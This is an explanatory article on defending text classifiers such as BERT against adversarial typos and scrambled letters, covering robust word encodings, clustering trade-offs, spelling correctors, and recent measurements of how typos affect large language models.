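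With two labels, the accuracy lost by joining two components that have different likeliest labels is the smaller of their margins. The margin is 0.54 − 0.06 = 0.48 for x and 0.32 − 0.08 = 0.24 for z, so the loss is 0.24. A rare input always has a small margin, so sentence encodings can merge a lot of text with a tolerable loss. "The movie was fun" may share a code with "the move was fun", but hardly anyone writes the second sentence in a review. Fid does not capture this because it uses the frequency of "move" in all text and ignores the surrounding words.

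### When merging is free, necessary or harmful

Wang and colleagues distinguish three cases. Robustness does not lower the best possible accuracy if x and z have the same most likely label. In the example above, if z were positive with probability 0.7, this accuracy would be 82% whether or not the two inputs shared a code.

If x and z have different most likely labels and the attacker can turn each into the other, a robust classifier must lose some standard accuracy. A classifier that labels x positive and z negative has a standard accuracy of 86% but a robust accuracy of zero, because the attacker can always switch to the input that it labels wrongly. The merged classifier keeps its 62% accuracy under attack. In an example from Wang and colleagues, most malware authors use the more convenient of two equivalent system functions, so that function is a useful warning sign until an attacker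 switches to the other one.

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues prove in *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (2022) that merging inputs never lowers the best possible robust accuracy if the attacker can turn each of them into all the others. An attacker who can reach one of these inputs can reach them all. A classifier that labels two of them differently therefore already fails on every input from which the attacker can reach them, so giving them the same label cannot lower its robust accuracy.

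In a test on 1,632 C++ files by 204 programmers, normalization lowered a neural network's accuracy on unaltered files from 88.4% to 78.7%. But against an attack designed with knowledge of the defence, it raised accuracy from 21.1% to 71.2%.

Merging can reduce robust accuracy when the attacker's changes work in only one direction. Suppose x can become z₁ or z₂, but neither can change back or become the other. Let x have mass 0.02 and z₁ and z₂ have mass 0.49 each, with different labels. All three inputs are in one component, so a classifier that merges the component gets 49% right, or 51% if x has the same label as z₁ or z₂. A classifier that labels z₁ and z₂ correctly but isn't robust at x has a robust accuracy of 98%. Merging performs so badly here because it makes the classifier robust at every input, however rare, and robustness at x, which has 2% of the mass, requires misclassifying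 z₁ or z₂, which each have 49%.

For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend merging only inputs that can turn into each other, and using adversarial training against one-way changes. In their malware experiment, they gave equivalent system functions a common code because an attacker can swap them in both directions. They then trained the detector against attackers who add superfluous function calls. Under attack, this detector missed 5.5% of the malware, while one with adversarial training alone missed 27.9% and an undefended one missed all of it. The detectors wrongly flagged similar shares of harmless programs, between 10.0% and 12.1%.

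Typos resemble the one-way case when the attacker has a single edit per word. "Abet" can become "aet" or "abot", but the attacker then has no edit left to continue to "at" or "about". *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to calculate how much merging a whole component loses in such a situation, by computing the best robust accuracy that any classifier could have on a given dataset. Examples conflict only if they have different labels and the attacker can turn them all into the same input. For each example v, let q_v be the probability that the classifier, which may choose labels at random, is correct whatever the attacker does. Within any set of conflicting examples, these probabilities add up to at most 1. The best robust accuracy is the largest average of q_v, weighted by how often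 each example occurs, that satisfies these limits.

If each text is one word, with the frequencies from the earlier table, and "at" and "abet" are positive while "about" is negative, then only "abet" and "about" conflict. The best classifier is correct under attack on "at" and "about" but not on "abet", so its robust accuracy is 60% + 35% = 95%. Separate codes for the three words achieve this, because "at" and "about" each have a single reachable code. A common code for the whole component allows only 65%. If the attacker could make any number of edits inside a word, however, each of the three words could become any of the others, and no classifier could exceed 65%.

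## How are words grouped to defend against typos?

To defend against typos, Jones and colleagues divide a vocabulary of frequent words into clusters, then assign every misspelling to one of them. The vocabulary contains the 100,000 most frequent words in the Corpus of Contemporary American English (560 million words of text from 1990 onwards) that also have a GloVe embedding. They use the embeddings only to filter the vocabulary, and the clusters depend on spelling and frequency, not meaning.

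An attacker can produce many more strings than that. By the count given earlier, a word of eight letters has up to 338 variants, so 100,000 such words would have about 34 million. The encoding function gives every possible string a code by three rules:

- A word in the vocabulary takes the code of its cluster.
- A string outside the vocabulary that is a typo of at least one vocabulary word takes the code of the most frequent such word.
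- Any other string takes a special code for unrecognised tokens.

Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016), in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, give the example of "mss", which could be "mess", "mass" or "miss" with a letter missing. The robust encoding ignores the rest of the sentence and always gives "mss" the code of its most frequent possible source word. A typo that is itself a real word keeps that word's code, so an attacker who changes "from" to "form" also changes the code, unless the two words share a cluster.

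Giving each typo the code of the most frequent word it could come from keeps the number of codes low for the words that count most in Stab, but it doesn't always maximize Stab. Suppose a typo could come from a word with frequency 0.03 in one cluster or from two words with frequency 0.02 each in another. Giving the typo the first cluster's code adds a code for each of the other two words and lowers Stab by 0.04, while giving it the second cluster's code lowers Stab by only 0.03.

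When the classifier is BERT, the encoding replaces each unrecognised string with [MASK], the token that marks a hidden word. In pre-training, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random and replaced 80% of those with [MASK], so BERT has already been trained on sentences with hidden words. [MASK] doesn't normally occur in fine-tuning, but here it does, because the training sentences go through the same encoding. However, the encoding makes all unrecognised words identical, so no classifier can distinguish two questions that differ only in the name of a rare medicine.

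An attacker cannot turn a vocabulary word into the marker, because any typo of a vocabulary word is either in the vocabulary itself or recognized as a typo of a word that is. Words outside the vocabulary lack this protection, and Stab does not measure this weakness because it sums over vocabulary words only. A larger vocabulary would leave fewer words unprotected, but each added word can also link words that previously had no typo in common.

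### Why perfect stability merges whole chains of words

The vocabulary can be represented as a graph with one point for each word and an edge between any two words that share a typo, meaning that some string is an allowed version of both. That string may be one of the two words, as with "lovely" and "lonely", which differ by one letter.

Stab, which is minus the average number of reachable codes per word, reaches its maximum of −1 only if every word has exactly one code. The attacker may leave a word unaltered, so this one code must be the word's own. If words w and w′ share the typo t, then t must have the code of w and also the code of w′:

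π(w) = π(t) = π(w′)

These equalities chain. "Best" and "bout" share the typo "bost", while "bout" and "bought" share "bougt", so perfect stability requires

π(best) = π(bost) = π(bout) = π(bougt) = π(bought)

"Best" and "bought" are four edits apart and have no typo in common, but they must have the same code. The same argument applies to any two words connected by a path of edges, so perfect stability requires all the words in each connected component of the graph to be in the same cluster.

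Giving each component one code is also enough for perfect stability, because any typo t of a word w then gets the same code as w. If t is in the vocabulary, it shares an edge with w and so belongs to the same component. If it isn't, all the vocabulary words that could have produced it share t as a typo, so they are in w's component, and t gets that component's code whichever of them is most frequent. The components are thus the finest clusters that achieve perfect stability, and Jones and colleagues use them as their first encoding.

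The encoded text can look like nonsense. For example, BERT receives "the but from" in place of "the best film". "Best" becomes "but" because the two words share the typo "bet", which puts them in the same component, and "but" is the most frequent word there. "Film" similarly becomes "from", with which it shares the typo "frlm".

Every allowed typo keeps a word's first and last letters, so all the words in a component share both. This prevents some opposites from sharing a code, such as "best" and "worst" or "good" and "bad". But "lovely" and "lonely" must still share one, as must "friend" and "fiend".

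Siew (2018), in *The orthographic similarity structure of English words*, shows how far such chains can reach. Siew took 40,468 English words and linked any two that differed by one inserted, deleted or substituted letter. The largest component contained 11,365 words, which were almost nine steps apart on average and 31 at most. Another 12,615 words formed 4,881 small groups of 2 to 34 words, and 16,488 had no neighbour. When Siew allowed only substitutions, the largest component shrank to 2,468 words, so allowing more kinds of edits can make components much bigger.

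These figures do not carry over directly to the typo encoding. Siew's edits may change the first or last letter, which adds links. But Siew's links join only words one edit apart, while two words that share a typo can be two edits apart. The general pattern probably does carry over. Short words tend to be frequent and have many neighbours, while long words tend to be rare and have few or none. Merging a minority of the vocabulary can therefore affect a large part of ordinary text.

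### Agglomerative clustering

Connected components give frequent words the same code even when only a rare word links them. To avoid this, Jones and colleagues built a second encoding that weighs stability against fidelity through the combined score from the previous section, Φ = γ Fid + (1 − γ) Stab. The method is agglomerative clustering, which builds large clusters by repeatedly joining smaller ones:

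1. Put each word in a cluster of its own.
2. List all pairs of adjacent clusters, meaning pairs with an edge between a word in one and a word in the other.
3. For each pair, calculate what Φ would be if the two clusters became one.
4. If no merger would raise Φ, stop.
5. Otherwise, carry out the merger that raises Φ the most, use the most frequent word in the new cluster as its code, and return to step 2.

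The main text describes the procedure this way. The appendix reverses the inequality and accepts mergers that lower Φ, which must be a slip.

The procedure only approximates the best clustering. It never separates words that it has joined, and it doesn't consider merging clusters that have no edge between them, even though this can raise stability by reducing the number of codes for another word that can reach both clusters.

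Jones and colleagues give the running time as O(N²E), where N is the number of words and E is the number of edges. Each merger reduces the number of clusters by one, so there are at most N rounds. In each round, the algorithm examines at most E pairs, and calculating the change in Φ for each pair takes O(N) time. With 100,000 words, N² alone is 10 billion.

*roben*, the code that Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) published with the paper, reduces this workload by starting from the connected components and splitting the work between parallel jobs. The split is harmless because clusters in different components are never adjacent. A word's own code and the codes its typos can reach also depend only on the clusters in its component, so merging clusters in one component doesn't affect the gains available in another.

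### Clustering "at", "about" and "abet"

An example shows how the procedure treats a rare word that shares typos with two frequent ones. Suppose "at" has frequency 0.5, "about" 0.4 and "abet" 0.01, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. As before, "abet" shares typos with both "at" ("aet") and "about" ("abot"), but "at" and "about" share none with each other.

With all three words apart, "at" and "about" have one code each and "abet" has three. Stab is −(0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.01 × 3) = −0.93. Fid is 0, because no word shares a code. With γ = 0.3,

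Φ = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−0.93) = −0.6510

If "abet" joins either neighbour, it still reaches the other's code, so it has two codes and Stab is −0.92. The loss of fidelity for a cluster of any size is S − Q/S, where S is the sum of its words' frequencies and Q is the sum of the squared frequencies. For "about" and "abet", the loss is 0.41 − 0.1601/0.41 = 0.0195, and for "at" and "abet" it is 0.51 − 0.2501/0.51 = 0.0196. If all three words share a code, Stab rises to −0.91, but the loss of fidelity is 0.91 − 0.4101/0.91 = 0.4593.

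| Clusters | 0.3 × Fid | 0.7 × Stab | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| all apart | 0 | −0.6510 | −0.6510 |
| "abet" with "at" | −0.0059 | −0.6440 | −0.6499 |
| "abet" with "about" | −0.0059 | −0.6440 | −0.6499 |
| all together | −0.1378 | −0.6370 | −0.7748 |

In the first round, "at" and "about" are not adjacent, so the procedure compares only merging "abet" with "at" and merging "abet" with "about". Both raise Φ, but merging with "about" gives a slightly higher value (−0.64985 against −0.64988) because "about" is slightly less frequent, so the merger reduces fidelity slightly less. In the second round, the only adjacent pair is "at" and the new cluster. Merging them would lower Φ to −0.7748, so the procedure stops, and the two frequent words, "at" and "about", keep different codes.

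Keeping "at" and "about" distinguishable sacrifices little robustness. An attacker can still change the code of "abet" by writing "aet", but "abet" makes up only 1% of the text in this example and far less of real English. Connected components would prevent this by making "at" and "about" indistinguishable everywhere.

### What γ = 0.3 does

The weight γ determines where the procedure stops. In the example, joining "abet" to "about" removes one code from a word of frequency 0.01 and costs 0.0195 in fidelity, so it raises Φ if

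(1 − γ) × 0.01 > γ × 0.0195

This holds when γ is below about 0.34. Adding "at" would remove another code from "abet" but lower fidelity by a further 0.4398, so it raises Φ only when γ is below about 0.022. When γ is between these two values, the procedure groups "abet" with "about" and leaves "at" out. At γ = 0 the procedure optimizes only stability, as connected components do, and at γ = 1 every word keeps its own code.

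The first threshold is close to one third because of a general bound. Suppose a word of frequency r is alone in its cluster but has several reachable codes. Merging it with a cluster whose code it can reach removes at least one of those codes, so the stability part of Φ rises by at least (1 − γ)r. The loss of fidelity is less than 2r, so the fidelity part falls by less than 2γr. The gain is therefore larger than the loss whenever γ is one third or less. With γ = 0.3, the procedure never stops while a word alone in its cluster still has two or more reachable codes.

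The case for merging two words is even stronger when they are one edit apart, because each can become the other. If both are still alone, merging them removes one of the codes that each word can be perturbed to. If their frequencies are a and b, the gain is at least (1 − γ)(a + b) and the loss is at most γ(a + b)/2, so the merger raises Φ for any γ below two thirds. "Lovely" and "lonely" would therefore join, as they do in connected components. Agglomerative clusters mainly keep apart frequent words that are linked only through rarer ones, and do much less to separate frequent words that differ by a single letter.

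Jones and colleagues chose 0.3 because it gave the highest robust accuracy on the SST-2 development set, a set of labelled reviews used for tuning. They then used the same clusters for all six tasks. Labels from SST-2 therefore influenced the encoding, though only through this number, and a different value might have worked better for another task.

### Why the code is an ordinary word

Jones and colleagues use each cluster's most frequent word as its code so that fine-tuning can build on what BERT learned about that word in pre-training. In principle, the code could be any symbol, such as the cluster's number in a list, and a network trained from scratch would have to learn what each code means anyway. But a new symbol would have no pre-trained embedding, so BERT would have to learn its meaning from the task's labelled examples. RTE has about 2,500 of these and MRPC about 3,500, and most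 of a large set of codes would occur rarely or never in so little text.

The most frequent word in a cluster is also the one the writer most likely used. In the cluster of "about" and "abet", 0.40/0.41, or roughly 98%, of the code's occurrences come from "about", and BERT then receives the word the writer used. Otherwise the code is misleading, as when "to abet a crime" becomes "to about a crime". Such replacements are much more common in a large component, where many frequent words share a code. Fine-tuning on encoded text lets BERT partly adapt to them. If "but" often stands for "best" in the training reviews, BERT can learn to treat "but" as a sign of praise where "best" would fit.

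The encoding also keeps misspellings from reaching BERT's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments and would usually split a misspelled familiar word into unfamiliar fragments. BERT instead receives either a correctly spelled word or the hidden-word marker.

### Scrambled letters

Chains cause no problem when the attacker can only rearrange a word's interior letters. Any string that can become "form" can also become "from", so every pair of words in a component is directly linked. The code described earlier, which keeps the outer letters and sorts the interior ones, turns "embedding" into "ebddeimng" and merges only words that the attacker can interchange. It also works without a word list, so it protects rare names as well as common words.

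Sakaguchi and colleagues had used the same information as the input to a spelling corrector, representing a word by its first letter, a count of each interior letter and its last letter. The corrector recovered 98.96% of scrambled words but only 85.74% of words with a deleted letter. Deletions, insertions and substitutions all change the collection of letters, so of the four single-letter typos, only swaps leave this code unchanged.

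The main worry about sorting letters is that different words may get the same code. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, found that only 1,372 of the 1,094,782 distinct words in the British National Corpus, or about 0.12%, shared a sorted form with another word, such as "salt" and "slat", "except" and "expect", or "form" and "from". These words make up a larger proportion of running text because some of them are very common. They occur 1,828 times each on average, or about 2.5 million times in total, which is one in forty of the corpus's roughly 100 million words.

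Context usually reveals which word the writer meant. Sperduti and Moreo hid such words in about 2.55 million sentences and compared the scores that BERT gave to the possible originals. The correct word scored highest in 96.58% of cases. BERT identified "form" 99.7% of the time but "spectre", whose alternative is "sceptre", only 39.1% of the time. Word frequency alone probably explains some of the average accuracy, since always guessing "from" over "form" would usually be right.

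They also trained small BERT-type models from scratch on Wikipedia. After 500,000 training steps, the average GLUE score was 0.712 for ordinary text and 0.675 for sorted text. After 2 million steps, the sorted-text model reached 0.709. The ordinary-text model did not get the extra training, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it suggests that sorting destroys little of the information that most of these tasks need. To a model that treats a whole word as one unit, "peorsn" is just another name for "person". The clearest exception was CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical. The score was 0.195 for ordinary text and 0.138 for sorted text, even after the longer training on sorted text.

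The loss varied more between tasks with a pre-trained BERT. Jones and colleagues found that the encoding for scrambled words lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 93.2% on SST-2 and left it at 87.7% on MRPC, but lowered it from 71.1% to 61.4% on RTE. Words with the same sorted form seem too rare to explain a drop of almost ten points. Names may be part of the reason, because they matter in RTE and many are outside the vocabulary. However, these accuracies are guaranteed against scrambling, while a simple search reduced the average accuracy of BERT without an encoding from 86.2% to 15.7%.

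Sorting every letter, including the first and last, would extend the guarantee to attackers who move those two letters, but it would also merge "listen" with "silent" and "who" with "how". In the same corpus, Sperduti and Moreo found 13,904 words that shared a fully sorted form, ten times as many as when the first and last letters stayed in place. A model trained on fully sorted text scored 0.694 on GLUE after 500,000 steps and the same after 2 million, so more training seems unable to recover some of the lost information.

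Human readers also depend on the outer letters, especially the first. Sakaguchi and colleagues describe a 2006 eye-tracking experiment in which readers looked at each point in a sentence for an average of 236 milliseconds when the spelling was normal, 244 when letters inside the words were jumbled, and 259 when letters at the beginning were jumbled. However, the example sentences in that experiment swap only two neighbouring letters per word, as in "probelm". An attacker who may use any order can turn "perturbation" into "peabreuottin", which the encoding handles just as easily but many readers would find harder to read.

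## How does guaranteed accuracy under typos compare with spelling correction and data augmentation?

Jones and colleagues tested their two typo encodings against three alternatives on six GLUE tasks. All five systems fine-tune the base version of BERT separately for each task, so they differ only in the text that BERT receives. The first alternative is BERT with ordinary training. The second is data augmentation, which adds four randomly misspelled copies of every training example. The third runs each sentence through a typo corrector before it reaches BERT. The corrector is a neural network from Pruthi and colleagues, designed to restore each word.

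The attacker may make one typo in every word. For the encodings, Jones and colleagues ran BERT on every encoding that these typos could produce for each test sentence. The other systems have too many possible inputs to check them all, so the researchers attacked those systems with a beam search, which goes through the sentence word by word, tries a few typos of each word and keeps the five most damaging versions so far. The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks, in per cent.

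| System | Unaltered text | Under typos | Meaning of the typo figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | upper bound |
| BERT with data augmentation | 83.1 | 12.2 | upper bound |
| BERT with typo corrector | 78.2 | 35.3 | upper bound |
| Connected components | 72.7 | 70.0 | exact |
| Agglomerative clusters | 76.1 | 71.3 | exact |

A better search could lower the first three typo figures, but not the figures for the encodings. So under the worst typos, agglomerative clusters are at least 36 percentage points more accurate than the typo corrector.

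The search for damaging typos was rather weak. For short words it tried four random typos, and for longer words it tried only deletions. With about five options per word, it tried roughly 500 versions of a twenty-word sentence. Pruthi and colleagues found insertions more damaging than deletions. One well-chosen insertion per film review cut BERT's accuracy to 46.2%, while one deletion cut it to 59.2%. BERT's true robust accuracy is therefore probably below 6.6%.

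Jones and colleagues also ran the search against the encodings, for which the exact accuracy under typos can be computed. The search overestimated it, giving 73.4% instead of 71.3% for agglomerative clusters and 70.6% instead of 70.0% for connected components. Most encoded sentences have only a few reachable codes, so there were few attacks for the search to miss. It probably missed more against plain BERT, for which almost every typo is a new input.

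### Training on random typos

Data augmentation raised BERT's average accuracy under attack by less than six points and lowered its accuracy on unaltered text by three points. On MRPC, accuracy under attack fell from 10.0% to 1.0%. The four random copies added for each training sentence are a tiny sample of its possible versions, and an attacker chooses versions that make the model fail.

Pruthi and colleagues saw similar results against much smaller attacks. When they doubled their training set with randomly misspelled film reviews, accuracy against the most damaging single edit fell from 45.8% to 41.0%. They also tried adversarial training, repeatedly adding misspelled reviews that fooled the current classifier. This raised accuracy against one edit to 47.0%, but accuracy against two edits was only 20.2%, compared with 24.6% for ordinary BERT. Both methods achieved low error on the training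 data, but the protection did not carry over to typos in new words. This is probably because BERT splits a misspelled word into fragments that may have little in common with those of any misspelling in the training data.

For images, adversarial training usually uses the network's gradients to search for the worst nearby input. Jones and colleagues could not apply this method to BERT because a typo can change the number of fragments BERT splits a word into.

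### The cost on unaltered text

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table compares plain BERT, agglomerative clusters and the typo corrector.

| Task | BERT, unaltered | Clusters, unaltered | Clusters, guaranteed | Corrector, unaltered | Corrector, under search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 89.6 | 53.2 |
| MRPC | 87.7 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 30.1 |
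| QQP | 91.3 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 52.0 |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 69.1 | 62.8 | 75.9 | 23.0 |
| QNLI | 88.6 | 76.6 | 71.9 | 80.5 | 32.3 |
| RTE | 71.1 | 59.2 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 21.3 |

On average, the clusters lower accuracy on unaltered text by 10.1 points, and the worst typos lower accuracy by another 4.8. So about two thirds of the total loss comes from merging words, and that loss occurs even when nobody attacks.

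Accuracy on unaltered text falls most on MNLI, from 84.6% to 69.1%. It falls least on MRPC and QQP, where the task is to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. One likely reason is that a word occurring in both texts gets the same code in both, so the encoding preserves the overlap between them. The guarantee is worthless on RTE because the two labels there are about equally common, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would also score about 50%, with or without typos.

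Whether the clusters' robustness justifies their lower accuracy on unaltered text depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a share q of all inputs comes from an attacker at least as strong as the beam search. BERT's overall accuracy is then at most 86.2 − 79.6q, and the clusters' is at least 76.1 − 4.8q, so the clusters are more accurate overall if more than about 13.5% of inputs are attacks. Against the typo corrector, the threshold is only about 5.5%, because the corrector also loses a lot of accuracy on unaltered text. On MRPC and RTE, the corrector is less accurate than the clusters even without typos.

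This balance depends on the weight γ, which sets how strongly the clustering favors fidelity over stability. On SST-2, connected components (γ = 0) have 80.6% accuracy on unaltered reviews and 80.1% guaranteed accuracy. With γ = 0.3, the figures are 83.1% and 80.7%. At much larger values, guaranteed accuracy falls because the extra codes help the attacker more than the finer distinctions help the classifier. On QQP, a smaller γ might have been better, since connected components reach 82.2% guaranteed accuracy, slightly more than the agglomerative clusters.

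At γ = 1, where no words are merged, the encoding is simply a spelling corrector that ignores context.

### Correcting the spelling first

Pruthi and colleagues' corrector uses context. It builds on Sakaguchi and colleagues' network, which reads the whole sentence in both directions and chooses one of 10,000 words for each position. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews with random typos, using the original words as the correct answers. This training requires no sentiment labels, so one corrector can serve several classifiers, much like an encoding.

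For words outside its vocabulary, the network outputs "unknown", and the developer must choose what to give BERT instead. Pruthi and colleagues tried passing the word on unchanged, using a second network with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, and substituting the neutral word "a". They also tested After the Deadline, an open-source spell checker. The table shows the results in per cent for film reviews when the attacker could use any kind of edit.

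| Defence | Words wrong | Sensitivity | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| After the Deadline | 11.2 | – | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Corrector, unknown words as written | 10.2 | 30.3 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Corrector, second network | 6.9 | 14.7 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Corrector, unknown words become "a" | 10.6 | 11.3 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

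The second network makes the corrector much better at recognizing words, but substituting "a" protects BERT slightly better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, which is the number of distinct inputs the classifier receives divided by the number of altered sentences. They measured it by trying every typo of one randomly chosen word per sentence. A corrector that makes more mistakes can still be safer if it makes the same mistake whatever the typo, because the attacker then has fewer inputs to choose from. The encodings use the same principle when they replace every unrecognized string with BERT's marker for a hidden word.

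Low sensitivity can also come with lower accuracy on unaltered text. In Pruthi and colleagues' test on 200 MRPC examples, replacing unknown words with "a" reduced that accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the corrector changed some correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words as written did not reduce it, and accuracy against two edits was 81.5%, compared with 82.5% when using "a".

Sensitivity is hard to compare across kinds of typo because it divides the number of distinct outputs by the number of possible typos. A nine-letter word has six possible swaps and 201 possible insertions. If all the swaps lead to the same output, the word's sensitivity to swaps is 1/6, or 17%, but if all the insertions lead to the same output, its sensitivity to insertions is only 0.5%. With "a" as the fallback, the measured values were 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for insertions, yet swaps did not lower accuracy,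 while a single insertion lowered it by 10.3 points. Stab, which Jones and colleagues use to choose their clusters, avoids this problem by counting the reachable codes without dividing by the number of typos.

Swaps did not lower accuracy: BERT scored 88.3% with no swaps, one swap or two. The corrector's input does not record the order of a word's interior letters, so swapping two of them cannot change its output. This amounts to a guarantee, even though the corrector uses context, because the information the attacker can change is removed before the sentence reaches the network.

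Insertions, deletions and substitutions do change the network's input, and the corrector's protection weakens as they accumulate. On SST-2, accuracy falls from 75.0% against one edit to 68.0% against two, and to 53.2% when Jones and colleagues tested it with typos in every word. They retrained the corrector and allowed more kinds of substitution, so the 53.2% is not strictly comparable. The agglomerative clusters guarantee 80.7% accuracy against typos in every word, more than the corrector achieved against a single edit, although Pruthi and colleagues started from a slightly less accurate BERT.

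### Why context makes a corrector hard to certify

A spelling corrector may restore "what a mss" to "what a mess", but if the attacker also changes "what" to "wht", the corrector may change "mss" to "miss" instead. Because a typo in one word can affect how another is corrected, an evaluator can't list the corrector's possible outputs word by word, as they could with an encoding.

Even if a corrector considered only one neighbour on each side of a word, finding its possible outputs for "movie" in "the movie was fun" would require 78 × 182 × 78 = 1,107,288 runs, compared with 182 lookups for an encoding. The network from Pruthi and colleagues reads the whole sentence, so an exhaustive check would need a run for each of the sentence's 86 million versions.

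Jones and colleagues point out that a perfect spelling corrector would be as stable as their encodings and lose less information. It would restore every altered sentence, so BERT would score 86.2% with or without typos. But existing correctors are far from perfect.

This typo rule also allows edits that no corrector can reliably reverse. One edit turns "They sold two houses" into "They sold two horses". A corrector that leaves the second sentence alone misses the attack, and one that changes it to "houses" corrupts genuine sentences about horses. Context helps only with typos that make the sentence implausible. Jones and colleagues see no fundamental conflict between context and robust encodings, but they leave designing stable encodings that use context as an open problem.

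### Scrambled letters

Scrambling is much easier to defend against. The encoding for scrambled words guarantees an average accuracy of 81.4% and lowers accuracy on unaltered text by 4.8 points, less than half the loss with the agglomerative clusters. Plain BERT's accuracy fell to 15.7% even though the search tried only five random orders per word. The loss on unaltered text again varies by task. On MNLI, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 75.9%, but plain BERT scored only 4.9% there against the search.

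### How much current language models lose to typos

BERT dates from 2018, and many people now classify text by describing the task to a much larger language model instead of fine-tuning one. Several papers have measured how typos affect these larger models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used six sets of multiple-choice questions and gave each word a 50% chance of a typo. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) altered a tenth of the words in questions on reading, common sense and arithmetic. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) altered a twentieth of the words in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The results from Zhu and colleagues are for typos made by hitting a neighbouring key.

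| Model | Source | Unaltered | With typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Romanou and colleagues | 78.64 | 74.36 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Romanou and colleagues | 73.97 | 64.65 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | Zhu and colleagues | 90.8 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | Zhu and colleagues | 90.5 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | Suresh and colleagues | 91.26 | 86.45 |
| GPT-4o mini | Suresh and colleagues | 82.10 | 74.85 |
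| Llama 3.1 8B | Suresh and colleagues | 66.7 | 51.01 |

Other studies found smaller losses. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) found that five smaller open models lost between 0.9% and 5.9% of their accuracy, depending on the kind of typing error. Accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words contained an error, then fell steeply. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text with two levels of keyboard typos, and the heavier level lowered scores by 0.89 to 4.02 points.

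Some of the disagreement probably arises because Zhu and colleagues let typos alter numbers, while Hu and colleagues left numbers intact. If a swap turns 48 into 84, the original answer to an arithmetic problem is no longer correct. When Zhu and colleagues swapped characters in problems that four open models had solved, the models failed on 77% of those with an altered number and 33% of the rest.

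It is also unclear whether reasoning helps. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with reasoning than without, but they tested it on only 100 questions per task, so chance may account for part of the difference. Hu and colleagues report that letting a model think before answering recovered almost all the accuracy lost to typing errors. Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from typos, missing function words and extra spaces only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

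Two sets of results involve tasks closer to those of Jones and colleagues. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on recognizing what a user wants from a short request. Random typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 6.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 25.9 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and a model's accuracy on unaltered requests did not predict the size of its drop. These figures come from a single random draw of typos on 500 requests. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* found that typos reduced accuracy less on language inference, the type of task in MNLI, than on arithmetic. The Qwen models' accuracy on language inference hardly changed with one typo per ten words.

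Correcting the text first still does not reliably help. In tests by Zhu and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, spell-checking recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key errors on reading questions, but it made results worse for swapped letters. Asking the model itself to repair the reading questions cut accuracy from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage needed for the answer. A corrector they built for the purpose restored the right word 67% to 70% of the time but brought no significant improvement in any of eight tests. Its confident mistakes did more harm than the misspellings, because a wrong but familiar word changes the meaning without any sign of an error.

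Encodings would cause the same problem for a language model that has not trained on encoded text. It would probably treat "the but from", the code for "the best film", as ordinary English, so a developer could not simply encode the input before passing it to the model.

These losses can't be compared with the robust accuracies of 6.6% for BERT and 71.3% for agglomerative clusters, because all the typos were random. If a model misclassifies one in a thousand versions of every sentence, random typos lower its accuracy by 0.1 points, but its robust accuracy is zero.

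The closest equivalent to the 2020 search is in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024), where Gan, Zhao and colleagues repeatedly sampled typos for the important words in a question and kept the edit most likely to cause a wrong answer. They ran the search on open models, and the resulting questions also lowered the accuracy of larger, closed models. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also includes an iterative typo attack, but it targets the confidence that models state in their answers.

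## Does grouping synonyms give the same guarantee?

The method for typos can also work for synonyms, because an evaluator can list the reachable codes of a sentence whenever the attacker chooses each replacement independently and the encoding treats each word separately. Jones and colleagues write that their framework extends easily to synonyms, but their experiments cover only typos and scrambled letters. The best-known encoding for synonyms is the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM), which Wang and colleagues first posted in 2019. It gives many synonyms, but not all, a common code, so it provides no guarantee by itself.

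### How SEM forms its clusters

SEM looks for synonyms in the counter-fitted embeddings of Mrkšić and colleagues. Let d(u, w) be one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors of two words, so that d is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Counter-fitting moves the vectors to reduce a sum of three kinds of penalty:

- for each pair of known antonyms, max(0, 1 − d(u, w)), which applies if the angle between them is less than a right angle
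- for each pair of known synonyms, d(u, w), which applies unless they point in the same direction
- for each pair of words that started close together, any increase in their distance

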